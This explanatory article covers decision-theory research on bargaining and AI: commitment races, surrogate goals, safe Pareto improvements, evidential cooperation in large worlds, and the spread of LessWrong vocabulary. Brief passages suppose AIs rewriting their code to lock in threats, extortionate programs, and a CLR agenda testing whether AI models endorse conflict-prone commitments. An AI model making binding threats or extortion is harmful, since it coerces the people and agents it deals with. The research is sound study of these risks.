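These two standards can conflict. For example, Ann and Bea can share $10 if they agree on a split, and otherwise get nothing. Bea has no use for more than $5. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives them $5 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most she could hope for, which is $10 for Ann and $5 for Bea, so Ann gets $6.67 and Bea gets $3.33. Economists take both solutions seriously. If Ann commits to the Kalai-Smorodinsky split and Bea to the Nash split, Ann will demand $6.67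 and Bea $5, so each will think the other is bullying her.

Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, but Kokotajlo argued that this might not hold for AIs. People find it hard to bind themselves for life, he said, whereas an AI could do it by changing its code. Some AIs might also have little reason to fear retaliation. He was not certain that commitment races would be a big problem, but thought the stakes were high enough to justify studying them.

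One defence is to avoid finding out what the other side has committed to. If you wear a blindfold in Chicken, the other driver gains nothing by throwing out their steering wheel, because you won't see it. But if they have already thrown it out, you won't know that you need to swerve. A LessWrong post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), proposed a similar defence: agents don't simulate each other until they have made their own commitments. Within four days its author had found a "potentially fatal flaw" in the argument, and now claimed only that the proposal might keep slightly incompatible commitments from ending in disaster.

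### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races happen only between agents who respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. He explains his alternative with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and neither gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. According to the reference entry *ultimatum game*, people in experiments almost always accept $5 and become more likely to reject an offer as it gets smaller.

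Suppose you think $5 each is fair, but the proposer demands $6. Under Yudkowsky's rule, as *Probabilistic Negotiation* restates it, you accept with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer then gets slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, so the demand gains them nothing. You still get $4 most of the time, which is better than always rejecting. You respond the same way whether or not the proposer committed to the demand before you chose your policy.

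The rule discourages unfair demands, but it is expensive if someone makes them anyway.

| Proposer demands | You accept just under | Proposer's average | Your average | Average amount lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% of the time | $5 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $7 | 71% | $5 | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| $8 | 63% | $5 | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| $9 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

The proposer may sincerely believe that an unequal split is fair. If Ann demands $6.67 because she follows the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and Bea thinks $5 each is fair, Bea will reject the split about a quarter of the time. Yudkowsky presented the rule in a work of fiction, where children who use it gradually come to agree on what is fair and reject fewer offers. A LessWrong commenter asked whether this makes them exploitable again. If Bea changes her standard after enough failed deals, Ann has a reason to hold out for more.

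The rule also works in Chicken. Suppose each driver loses 100 in a crash, but if only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. If they toss a coin to decide who swerves, each gains 2 on average. Against someone who has committed to going straight, you can swerve 97% of the time and still leave them with an average of less than 2. You lose about 4 on average, compared with 100 if you never swerve.

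It helps much less against blackmail. A blackmailer's fair share is nothing, so you have to refuse often enough to make the threat unprofitable. Carrying out the threat costs him so little that, in the game at the start of this section, you can pay just under one time in six. Against a blackmailer who threatens you regardless, you lose about $43 on average, which is slightly less than the $50 you lose by never paying and far more than the $10 you lose by always paying.

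Critics object more generally that an opponent may commit to a demand because they expect you to follow a different policy. The opponent will regret this when they meet you, but you still suffer the damage. They may also try to change your standard of fairness by punishing you more the further it is from theirs. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent agents not to do this, and would refuse to give in to one that did. Kokotajlo agrees that agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle such conflicts well, but is less confident that the AIs people build will be rational in that sense.

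### Surrogate goals

Some researchers look for ways to reduce the harm from threats, which they assume agents will sometimes carry out. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's research page *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed one such method in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann described it publicly in 2017 and coined the term "surrogate goals".

In Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Alice worries that someone will threaten to kill her unless she pays. She changes her goals so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. A blackmailer can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice will pay him as readily as before, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes a harmless piece of metal instead of killing her.

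For this to work, blackmailers have to believe that Alice has really changed her goals. The new threat should also be about as costly to carry out as the old one, because a cheaper threat puts Alice in a weaker position. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models this with the Nash bargaining solution. If carrying out the threat would cost the victim T and the threatener C, and the threat is certain to be credible, the ransom R maximises (T − R)(C + R), so:

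R = (T − C) / 2

Suppose Alice would lose 50 whether the blackmailer killed her or made the sphere. If he would lose 20 by killing her, the ransom is 15, but if he would lose only 2 by making the sphere, it rises to 24. Baumann adds in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides may not know how attractive each threat is, which makes it harder to match the threats.

Yudkowsky thought of surrogate goals independently and found a different problem. Once Alice really cares about spheres, she has a reason to protect herself against threats to make spheres, perhaps by adopting another surrogate goal. Baumann suggested that she could commit to not changing her goals again. He also thought that a follower of UDT would avoid the problem, because she could keep her original goals and adopt a policy of responding to sphere threats as if she cared about spheres.

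### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals led to a more general idea, the safe Pareto improvement, and to theorems about it. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagine two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each leaves the decision to an expert representative, and neither government can predict what the representatives will do. If both representatives send an army to claim the desert, there will be a devastating war.

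The governments can agree to instruct their representatives to leave the armies at home and send only the countries' leaders, but to treat a clash between two leaders as being as bad as a war. The representatives' incentives are the same as before, so they should make the same demands, but if both claim the desert, nobody gets hurt. Each government makes its instructions conditional on the other's, since otherwise one could cheat by sending an army.

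A safe Pareto improvement is a change like this that is certain to leave every party at least as well off as before. Nobody has to predict how the original game would have gone or agree on what is fair. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Under these assumptions, deciding whether such an improvement exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large game.

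*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) allows more kinds of agreement than earlier work, including ones in which players pay each other. In one example, two players replace a game of Chicken with a milder version.

| | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | −9 each | −2 each |
| One goes straight, the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
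| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

The players first commit to the real actions and payments that each result will require, then choose their moves on paper. Every payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5, which leaves their incentives unchanged. The extra value comes from an option that one player would never choose alone, because it can give her nothing and the other player 8. If they use that option and he pays her 3, he ends up with 5 and she ends up with 3. Someone who would have won the original game by throwing out their steering wheel still wins, but a crash does much less harm.

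Players without such an option can sell a kind of reverse insurance. An outsider pays them in advance, and in return they promise that if they crash on paper, they will really cooperate and give the outsider the value they save. They keep the payment whatever happens, and their incentives don't change. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that, with a suitable buyer, this works for almost any game in which the players' interests are not completely opposed. They also tested the other methods on 50,000 random games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and found that payments made improvements considerably more common and larger.

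*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) extends the theory to commitments that others can verify only afterwards. It gives efficient methods for finding improvements in some cases and proves that other cases are computationally hard. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the theory to someone who decides which game other people will play, and shows how to tell that one game is better than another without predicting the outcome of either.

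An improvement that benefits everyone is useful only if each party wants to adopt it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, examines when players would. Each player uses a program that makes the same demands it would have made anyway. If the demands conflict, each program proposes outcomes that are better for both sides, and they adopt one if their proposals match. Under certain assumptions about what the players believe and can verify, each player prefers to use such a program, and neither ends up worse off than if they had given in completely. In earlier work, DiGiovanni and Clifton let programs reveal a player's private information on the condition that the other side's program does the same.

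If several improvements are available, the players still have to bargain over which to use. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments tends to make this bargaining harder. Players may also demand more once they know that conflict would do less harm, as insured drivers may take more risks. Anyone who expects this has a reason not to take part. CLR's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes a February workshop on how AI companies could make these improvements more likely, and an April research agenda. The agenda includes tests of whether current AI models endorse commitments that would rule the improvements out.

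### What the decision theories guarantee

Safe Pareto improvements make threats less destructive, but they don't show that a rational agent will refuse to give in. Neither do the theorems about programs that read each other's code. Under the "folk theorems" of game theory that Sauerberg and Oesterheld summarise, players who can make commitments can reach any feasible outcome in equilibrium, including extortion, as long as each gets at least what they could guarantee alone.

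For example, in Hofstadter's prisoner's dilemma, one program could cooperate 40% of the time with an opponent that always cooperates with it, and defect against any other. An opponent that always cooperates gets $1.20 on average, and the extorting program gets $4.20. An opponent that refuses gets only $1. If the cooperating program would defect against anything except this extorter, neither programmer can gain by switching programs. Two programs that each defect unless the other always cooperates, and so earn $3 each, are also in equilibrium, and the theorem doesn't favour either pair.

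UDT and functional decision theory (FDT) don't settle the matter either. Whether an agent using them refuses a threat depends on which blackmailers it expects at the start and how it thinks their choices depend on its own, and neither theory has a general method for working out that dependence. You can design an agent that never gives in to threats, but nobody has proved that UDT or FDT requires this.

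Dai, who created UDT, wrote in the discussion of Kokotajlo's post that he had thought about the problem of commitment races on and off since 2009 without making much progress. He was unsure that it has a good solution even in theory, and thought rational agents might simply try to win the races as cleverly as they can.

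## Cooperation with distant civilisations, 2016–2026

The reasoning behind acausal blackmail also gives strangers a reason to help each other. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argued that people should give weight to the values of civilisations they will never meet, because doing so makes those civilisations more likely to give weight to ours. He had the idea after talking to Lukas Gloor about decision theory and the multiverse, and called it multiverse-wide superrationality, after Hofstadter's term. Researchers now call it evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

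### Why distant values might matter

The argument has four steps:

1. The universe probably contains a vast number of civilisations that we can never reach or hear from.
2. Some of their members think about problems like this one in the way we do, but want different things.
3. If we decide to help other value systems whenever we can do so cheaply, our decision is evidence that these agents decide the same.
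4. Everyone who cares about what happens in distant places then gets more of what they want than if each agent served only its own values.

The first step has reasonable support from physics. Space may be infinite, eternal inflation implies many universes, and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics implies countless branches. Nguyen and Aldred (2024) point out in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* that the step needs only one of these to be true. If none is, intelligent life might be so rare that there is hardly anyone to cooperate with.

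For the second step, Oesterheld argued that a decision theory doesn't determine an agent's goals, so agents who share your decision theory may have almost any goals.

ECL requires less of its participants than acausal trade does. They treat their own decisions as evidence of what others will decide, so they don't have to model or check on a particular partner. ECL also seems to leave no room for commitment races, as a comment on LessWrong's copy of an ECL FAQ notes. This is probably because nobody is responding to anybody else's commitments.

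As in Drescher's account of acausal self-interest, the agents you help need not be the ones who help you. In their FAQ *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, Nguyen and Aldred (2024) imagine that Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's is evidence about Charlie's, and Charlie's is evidence about Alice's. They think Alice should help Charlie. She would be following the rule "help whoever's choice is evidence about yours", and if Bob follows the same rule, he will help her.

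### How strong the correlation must be

Suppose one kind of civilisation wants only to reduce suffering and another wants only to create art, and both care about the whole universe. Each has already done most of the easy work towards its own goal at home, so with the same effort it can produce either 1 unit of what it wants or 3 units of what the other kind wants.

If only one civilisation of each kind exists, you lose 1 unit by helping the other. Let d be the amount by which your decision to help raises the probability that the other helps you. You gain 3d units on average, so helping is worthwhile only if d is above 33 percentage points. The decisions of two civilisations that have never met are unlikely to be that closely linked.

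Now suppose there are N other civilisations of each kind. Your choice is also evidence about the ones that share your values. Let s be the amount by which your helping raises the probability that each of those helps the other side too, at a cost to the values you share. Helping then pays if:

3 × d × N > 1 + s × N

When N is very large, the 1 hardly matters, and the condition is simply that d must be more than a third of s.

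| Others of each kind | s (same values) | d (different values) | Units lost | Units gained | Does helping pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.3% | 0.2% | 3,001 | 6,000 | Yes |
| 1 million | 0.03% | 0.02% | 301 | 600 | Yes |
| 1 million | 0.3% | 0.05% | 3,001 | 1,500 | No |

Making every correlation ten times weaker, as in the second row, doesn't change the answer. This is why ECL requires a large universe, and why its supporters aren't troubled that any particular alien's choice is barely correlated with ours.

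Nguyen and Aldred's own model has a million agents divided equally among 100 value systems. Each agent can take $1 for its own value system or split $3 equally among all 100. With s at 0.2% and d at 0.1%, taking the dollar is worth about $21 to an agent's values across the universe, and sharing is worth about $30. Sharing is worth less than taking the dollar when d falls below about 0.07%, again about a third of s.

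Oesterheld argues that multiplying tiny influences by huge numbers need not amount to Pascal's mugging, using the example of a box of a million balls, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue. The box almost certainly contains many blue balls. Similarly, if your choice has a small and largely independent chance of making a difference to each of a billion agents, it almost certainly makes a difference to some. The comparison with the mugging is fair only if you think you probably influence nobody but have a slight chance of influencing everybody.

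The ratio of d to s is harder to defend. Oesterheld's simplest calculation assumes that all cooperating agents make the same choice, so d equals s and your own values deserve no priority. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, sketches a model of decision-making in which agents correlate much more strongly with those who share their values. If he is right, most people could be in the table's last row. He thinks this undermines ECL as a guide for humans and early AIs, and probably for advanced superintelligences too.

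Nguyen and Aldred had already written that the size of the ratio was highly contested. Nguyen thought it was high enough to make cooperation worthwhile, but nobody has a way to measure it.

### The compromise utility function

A universe with countless value systems also raises the question of how much weight each should get. Oesterheld proposed that all the cooperating agents act on one compromise utility function:

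u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ

A utility function gives each outcome a number according to how much an agent wants it. Here u₁ to uₙ are the utility functions of the cooperating agents, and each λ is a weight. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi explains why u* is a weighted sum. It assumes that if every agent likes one prospect at least as much as another, the compromise should rank it at least as high. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so you could even give all the weight to yourself.

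Oesterheld thought the weights should be impartial. If two agents each favour their own values, one may refuse to give up some amount x when the other would gain slightly more than x, and the other may later refuse a similar sacrifice. Both would have done better if both had made the sacrifice. He was "moderately confident" that any biased compromise wastes gains in this way, but had no formal proof.

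Impartial weights are hard to define because multiplying an agent's utility function by 100 leaves the agent's preferences unchanged but gives the agent 100 times the influence on the sum. If each function were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a millionaire compromising with a beggar would devote half her resources to the beggar's wishes and get little back, so she would have no reason to join. Oesterheld preferred weights that give every participant the same expected gain, but he left open how to measure that gain.

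The result is closer to a bargain than to a moral theory, although everyone works for everyone's preferences. A participating billionaire's preferences would count for far more than a participating beggar's. Agents who would never cooperate for these reasons, including animals, young children and causal decision theorists, count only where a participant cares about them. Oesterheld does care about them, and doesn't think ECL could replace ordinary altruism.

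Civilisations that can't affect each other can usually pursue the compromise separately, without having to coordinate their plans as they might in everyday bargaining. Coordination still matters for some goals. For example, someone who wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to exist somewhere in the universe gains nothing from a second proof.

### What it would change in practice

Nobody can list the values of alien civilisations, so Oesterheld looked for actions that would help many value systems at once. Aliens will care less than people do about the Bible or the United States, but many probably care about satisfying the preferences of others. He therefore favoured promoting concerns that many kinds of agent are likely to share and encouraging people to reflect on their values. A utilitarian, as he mostly is, should also give more weight to things other than welfare.

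He also advised against campaigning to move a typical society towards your own priorities. Campaigning for more concern about suffering at the expense of art is evidence that art lovers elsewhere are campaigning for the reverse, and the efforts cancel out. He quoted a similar proposal by the philosopher Toby Ord that charities on opposite sides of the gun control debate should divert some of their money to a cause they both support.

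The compromise would also change how you deal with opponents on Earth. Suppose two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. If both players' values are equally common in the universe, a player who accepts ECL should count the total, which is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. In repeated games, though, Oesterheld thought such a player might still have to punish defection, because an opponent who doesn't accept ECL would otherwise defect every time.

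Perhaps his most important recommendation was to make sure that future superintelligent AIs reason correctly about decision theory. Such an AI could learn far more about distant values than people can, and could drop the compromise if it found that nobody else was out there. He considered programming alien values directly into an AI, but warned that if ECL turned out to be a mistake, that AI would be much worse for us than one that served human values.

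Lukas Finnveden, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, examined these consequences in *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023). According to Nguyen and Aldred, his main conclusion is that people should try hard to get powerful AIs to take part in ECL, whether or not the AIs share human goals.

A commenter on their FAQ doubted that anyone would solve decision theory in time to build it into an AI, and preferred to make AIs good at philosophy and let them solve it. Nguyen largely agreed, but worried that training might accidentally push an AI towards one theory. The 2026 experiment with Kimi later showed that training can have such an effect.

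Estimates of ECL's importance are personal guesses. Oesterheld thinks acting on ECL benefits his values as much as multiplying his resources, and those of the like-minded agents he influences, by 1.5 to 5. Finnveden estimates that ECL makes the case for building AIs that benefit other value systems 1.5 to 10 times stronger. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that knowing all the answers about ECL would be 5–10% as valuable as knowing all the answers about how to align AI. He later said two of the figures behind this guess seemed too low.

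### Objections and replies

ECL fails at the third step if causal decision theory (CDT) is right, because nothing we do affects distant agents. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory*, had noted that cooperating with a distant causal theorist would also be foolish, since the theorist would not cooperate in return. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, lists evidential decision theory, functional decision theory and some variants of CDT as theories that can support ECL. Functional decision theory may offer less support than its defenders would like, because nobody has worked out how it applies to agents who are similar but not identical.

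Supporters reply that causal decision theory has serious faults of its own. Nguyen and Aldred cite a case that Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer published in 2021. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a customer may buy at most one. She has put $3 in each box she predicted the customer would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. She can't have predicted that the customer would buy both, so at least one box contains $3. A causal decision theorist must therefore think that at least one box has a 50% or better chance of containing the money. That box seems to be worth at least $1.50, so he buys it. But buyers find the money only a quarter of the time, and lose 25 cents on average.

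Someone unsure which decision theory is right could cooperate as a hedge, because far more is at stake if evidential decision theory is true. Nguyen and Aldred are uncomfortable applying this argument to someone nearly certain of causal decision theory, and rely instead on their view that such certainty is unjustified.

Human choices may also correlate too weakly with anyone else's to matter. Oesterheld discussed experiments in which people played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Of those who knew that the other player had defected, 97% defected, as did 84% of those who knew that the other had cooperated. When people didn't know, only 63% defected. This pattern would make sense if people treated their own choice as evidence about the other player's, since that evidence is useless once they know what the other player did. The usual explanation is that people are irrational, and Oesterheld doubted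 that most people have strong intuitions of this kind. He relied instead on the large number of agents. If 99.99% of them had no correlation with us, but each of a billion others became 1% more likely to cooperate when we do, we could expect 10 million more cooperators.

Distant agents also face different choices from ours, and none of their options is labelled "cooperate". Nguyen and Aldred suggest that our choices correlate with theirs on the more abstract decision of whether to commit to serving the values of everyone who takes part. A commenter on the FAQ objected that a commitment made now does not settle what you do later, and that when the time comes to give something up, your choice may be evidence only about agents in the same concrete situation. Nguyen and Aldred also know of unpublished work arguing that the differences between agents' options make ECL irrelevant. They disagree,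 but consider the problem real.

Ignorance of alien values is a less serious difficulty. It doesn't make serving only our own values safer, because we don't know how common those are in the universe either. People on Earth already want many different things, so Oesterheld saw no reason to assume that his own values were more widespread than his neighbours'.

Knowing more about the other players can make cooperation less likely. In one of Oesterheld's stories, you are about to post your move in a game like the one Hofstadter played with his friends. A postal worker who predicts these games almost perfectly tells you that 18 of the 19 other players will defect. Your choice now gives you almost no new evidence about theirs, so you have no evidential reason to cooperate. The others defect because the postal worker has told them much the same thing.

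Learning about your own position can have the same effect. Oesterheld imagines two people who will share a machine that makes either strawberry or vanilla cake. The first likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the second likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. Each will have two buttons and may press only one, which sends either one cake to themselves or 1.2 cakes to the other. If we count a cake of the less-liked flavour as 1 and the better-liked as 2, and give each flavour an even chance, the possible plans compare as follows:

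| Plan | First person, if vanilla | Second person, if vanilla | Each person's average before they know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their cake | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Each sends cake to the other | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Both send cake to whoever likes it more | 0 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

Before they know the flavour, both prefer the last plan. Once they learn that the machine makes vanilla, the first person gets nothing from the plan and would do better to back out. Oesterheld's solution is to be updateless, like someone who pays in the counterfactual mugging, and keep to the plan that was best beforehand. People who are not updateless have a reason to commit before they learn too much. Nguyen and Aldred add that distant superintelligences may already know everything about us, in which case our choices would leave them nothing to influence.

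An infinite universe raises another problem. If infinitely many copies of you each gain $1, the total is infinite, and it is no larger if each gains $2, so cooperating and defecting seem equally good. Philosophers have suggested comparing totals over larger and larger regions, giving less weight to places that take longer to describe, or using numbers that distinguish between sizes of infinity. Nguyen and Aldred find none of these fully satisfactory, but regard infinity as a problem for all of ethics. That is only partly reassuring, because an ordinary act has finite effects that we can compare, while under ECL even a small choice may influence an infinite amount of value.

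### Soares, Critch and Bostrom on what agents owe each other

Other writers have asked whether acausal reasoning would make a superintelligence treat humanity well. Nate Soares, a co-author of functional decision theory, argued that it would not in "Decision Theory Does Not Imply That We Get to Have Nice Things" (2022). He was responding to the idea that an AI with no interest in humans might leave us a few stars because agents with the right decision theory cooperate. In his example, Omega's little sister Omicron fills both of Newcomb's boxes without predicting anything. An agent that follows a logical decision theory takes both, because it takes one box only when doing so earns more money. Such an AI would likewise spare us only if it got something in return, and its builders can't read its intentions well enough to make their help conditional on those intentions.

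Soares's argument is about a bargain between the AI and us, so it doesn't rule out ECL. An AI that accepted ECL might give our values some weight because of what it expected from distant civilisations, but only as far as those values were common among the agents taking part.

Andrew Critch, who proved that time-limited versions of FairBot cooperate, was more optimistic in "Acausal Normalcy" (2023). He thought deals between pairs of agents mattered less than norms that many civilisations could each work out and expect others to follow. He expected these norms to resemble familiar human ones, such as respecting other people's boundaries, so someone worried about acausal trade would do well to be good in the ordinary sense. This is close to Oesterheld's advice to favour widely shared values. It is easier to follow because it doesn't require assigning weights to different values, but it depends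 on a guess about what alien societies would agree on.

Nick Bostrom discussed cooperation between civilisations that build AIs as early as 2014. In "AI Creation and the Cosmic Host" (2024), he suggested that powerful beings may already exist whose preferences and agreements set norms for the cosmos. They might include alien superintelligences, a god, or whoever runs our world if it is a simulation. Bostrom argued that we may have both moral and self-interested reasons to build an AI that would be a good citizen among them, and that it may be arrogant to insist on human norms no matter what. His argument doesn't depend on evidential decision theory, because some of these beings might be able to affect us directly. He also recommends more humility than Oesterheld, who would have us bargain as one participant among many.

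### Who works on it

Few people have worked on ECL, and nobody has published a count. Oesterheld, Gloor, Treutlein, Finnveden, Nguyen, Aldred and DiGiovanni wrote most of the best-known work. In 2024, Nguyen and Aldred knew of no organisation that specialised in ECL, but they listed the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a team at Open Philanthropy and a couple of researchers at Carnegie Mellon University as having worked on it. They estimated that a newcomer could reach the frontier of knowledge in about three months of half-time study. They also knew of no public critique of ECL, though DiGiovanni published one in 2025.

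CLR's *Overview* of the subject lists work from 2017 to 2025 and states that ECL is not currently one of its research priorities.

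## How the terms are used, inside and outside the community

Few people do research on acausal cooperation, but many more use the vocabulary that developed around it. On LessWrong, a word like "one-box" can stand for a whole argument, set up a joke or show that the writer belongs there. As the words have spread, people have begun to use them more loosely.

| Term | Technical sense | Looser uses |
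|---|---|---|
| Omega | A near-perfect predictor who sets Newcomblike problems | Any being whose word settles the facts of a hypothetical |
| One-boxing | Taking only the opaque box | Doing whatever pays, however odd the reasoning looks |
| Acausal | With no causal link between the agents | Any unspoken cooperation, such as voting |
| Basilisk | Roko's argument about an AI that punishes ungenerous donors | Any vengeful AI, or any idea that harms whoever learns of it |

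The list of links beneath *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's 2008 post about Omega, is one record of the spread. It contains about 240 later posts and comments, the latest from 19 June 2026. About 170 date from before 2015, 14 from 2015 to 2018, and more than 50 from the years since. The lull came when many users had left for other sites, which is why the 2016 survey was of a "diaspora". The list omits mentions of Omega that don't link to the post, and it counts some articles twice because they were published on two forums.

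Many of the links were meant for beginners. Two reading lists from October 2010 and one from July 2011 link to the post, as do MIRI's research guide of November 2014 and ten welcome threads for new members posted between December 2011 and January 2017. A reading group linked to it in February 2025. Because regular users told them where to learn the vocabulary, newcomers did not have to pick it up by watching others.

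Fiction helped too. Users linked to the post while discussing *Twilight* fan fiction in 2010 and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel in 2012. Scott Alexander, one of LessWrong's best-known writers, wrote a short story about acausal trade, "The Demiurge's Older Brother" (2017), in which a new superintelligence works out that an older one probably exists and bargains with a model of it. Yudkowsky's "planecrash", a very long story written with a co-author, includes the lessons in which children learn how often to reject an unfair offer. A December 2024 review of "planecrash" has the second-highest score in the list of links. Stories make these ideas easier to grasp, but they aren't evidence that the ideas work, because the author decides what every predictor does.

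### Omega and the removal of excuses

In the counterfactual mugging, which Nesov posted on LessWrong in March 2009, Omega is "absolutely honest and trustworthy", so readers couldn't refuse to pay on the grounds that Omega might be lying.

LessWrong users turned this into a general technique, which they call "the least convenient possible world". Suppose you ask a friend whether a doctor may kill a healthy traveller to save ten patients who each need a different organ. Your friend says no, because the patients' bodies would probably reject the organs. That may be true, but you still don't know what your friend thinks about killing one person to save ten. So you ask again about a world in which every organ is a perfect match.

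A writer can also use Omega to test an objection to Pascal's wager. An atheist may object that God might prefer honest doubters to people who believe for a reward. Omega then announces that either there is no God or the Catholics are right about everything. If the atheist still wouldn't convert, they must have another objection.

People who resist a hypothetical sometimes improve on it, though. One user suggested that the ten patients could play Russian roulette, with the loser's organs going to the other nine. One person would still die, but it would be someone who was already in danger and had agreed to the risk. The person who posed the problem approved of this answer, then ruled it out by making the traveller the only person with a compatible blood type.

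Omega can tell you the facts of an imaginary world, but another user pointed out that nobody can stipulate that you have analysed the scenario wrongly. If Omega says that killing your children would make you perfectly happy, you can still ask whether a person who felt that way would be you in any sense you care about.

Omega is also a running joke. When someone asked for it to appear less often, the writer he was addressing replied that it made the problem tidier, and added, "Also it's funny." In one variation on Nesov's counterfactual mugging, Omega asks you to murder 15 people, because if the coin had landed the other way it might have explained how to build a friendly AI. In another user's version, it asks you to blow up the observable universe, because with the other coin result it would have filled ten regions of that size with "CEV-output". Neither user explained the counterfactual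 mugging or CEV, Yudkowsky's proposal for a benevolent AI, though readers need to know both to follow the jokes.

### One-boxing without the boxes

"One-box" is useful partly because the labels on the boxes vary. The box that may hold the million is B in Yudkowsky's 2008 post but A in a glossary on LessWrong's wiki. "I would take only box A" is therefore ambiguous, while "I would one-box" means the same thing in both versions.

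The shared rules also let people settle small questions quickly. A commenter on the 2008 post planned to open the opaque box first and take the other box only if the first was empty, hoping to trap Omega in an endless calculation. Someone replied that Omega would foresee this and leave the opaque box empty, so the commenter would get $1,000. A third person noticed that Omega could also fill the box, since the commenter would then take only that one, so either prediction would come true. Another user preferred a plan that would force Omega to be wrong, and thought this might be more fun than having the $1,000.

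The word soon came to cover choices that involved no boxes. In a discussion of Pascal's wager in the least convenient possible world, one user said he was tempted to become a Catholic "for the same reason I would one-box on Newcomb", meaning that he wanted the reward. The comparison saved him from repeating the argument for one-boxing, but it obscured the fact that Omega responds only to what you choose, while the God of the wager also cares what you believe, and most people can't change their beliefs by deciding to.

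*Hyperstition as the Natural Enemy of Rationality* (June 2026), the most recent post in the list of links, is about that second kind of case. It begins with a saying that LessWrong readers know well, that you want to believe a box contains a diamond if and only if it does. It then describes a box that will contain a diamond only if you believe it will, and the saying breaks off with "Uh...". The joke depends on readers recognising the original. The problem differs from Newcomb's because the belief can cause the good result, so even a causal decision theorist could have a reason to hold it.

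On LessWrong, people who call themselves one-boxers are usually giving their answer to the idealised problem, and not always predicting what they would do in real life. One user said that if Omega turned up at his apartment that evening, he would not one-box, because he had no good reason to believe in such a being. The label also places the speaker in the site's majority, since nine in ten of the users who took a side in the 2012 survey chose one-boxing.

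### How far "acausal" stretches

LessWrong defines acausal trade for agents with no contact of any kind, but few of the examples that people now give meet that standard.

*Humans do acausal coordination all the time* begins with voting. One vote is very unlikely to decide an election, so voting hardly seems worth the trouble. The usual reply is that democracy would collapse if everybody thought that way. The post describes this reply as acausal reasoning, in which voters treat their own decision as a guide to what like-minded people will do.

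A commenter objected that election results are public, so voting today adds to a turnout figure that may encourage others to vote next time, which is ordinary causation. Someone else observed that nothing in the observable universe is entirely cut off from the rest, so a strict definition would rule out every example from human life.

Another user found it suspicious that people mostly apply the argument to voting, where they like the conclusion. If you are in effect deciding for everyone who reasons as you do, that should be true in every situation. Suppose a million people reason alike and each is deciding whether to take a one-in-a-million risk of death. By this logic, anyone who takes the risk is choosing for all of them and should expect about one death.

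In another discussion, someone asked whether any trade is fully causal. You put money into a vending machine because you predict it will give you a drink, and the owner installed it because he predicted people would pay. If these predictions make the sale partly acausal, then almost every human transaction is partly acausal, and the word no longer distinguishes one kind of trade from another.

*Who's afraid of acausal trades?*, a LessWrong post that quotes Claude 4.6, proposes dropping the term "acausal trade" because it defines a concept by what it is not. The post instead contrasts "interaction-based" trades with "information-based" ones. In one example, a trusted friend tells you that a machine will send $50 to a charity you like if you put an apple in it. In another, you find evidence that an ancient civilisation would have made the same donation in return for an apple in the right place,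 and that its descendants probably still exist.

Several commenters answered that these trades are causal, because the apple brings about the donation. In a real acausal trade, your partner never sees the apple and donates only because he predicts that you will put it there. You would need a reason to think his prediction depends on what you actually do, because otherwise you could keep the apple and still get the donation. The post says a reliable correlation would be enough for a trade, but its examples don't show how two strangers could have one.

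Another commenter doubted that such strangers could find each other among all the possible civilisations. About half of the civilisations that cared about apples might want your apple somewhere else, the commenter argued, and might donate to a "Puppy-Kicking Foundation" if you put it in the wrong place.

The new name would make the idea easier to explain, but it would hide the disputed step. People have argued since Nozick about whether your choice gives you a reason to expect something it does not cause, while everybody accepts that people trade on incomplete information.

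### The basilisk in public

Of these terms, the basilisk has spread furthest outside the community. In 2015, the Canadian musician Grimes put a character called Rococo Basilisk in her video for "Flesh Without Blood". She described the character as "doomed to be eternally tortured by an artificial intelligence" but also a little like Marie Antoinette. Three years later, Elon Musk thought of the same pun on Roko and rococo, looked it up online and found that Grimes had already used it. He posted the phrase on Twitter and got in touch with her, and they became a couple. Grimes said that he was the first person in three years to understand the joke. The pun showed them that they had both read the same strange things, as "CEV-output" had done for people on LessWrong.

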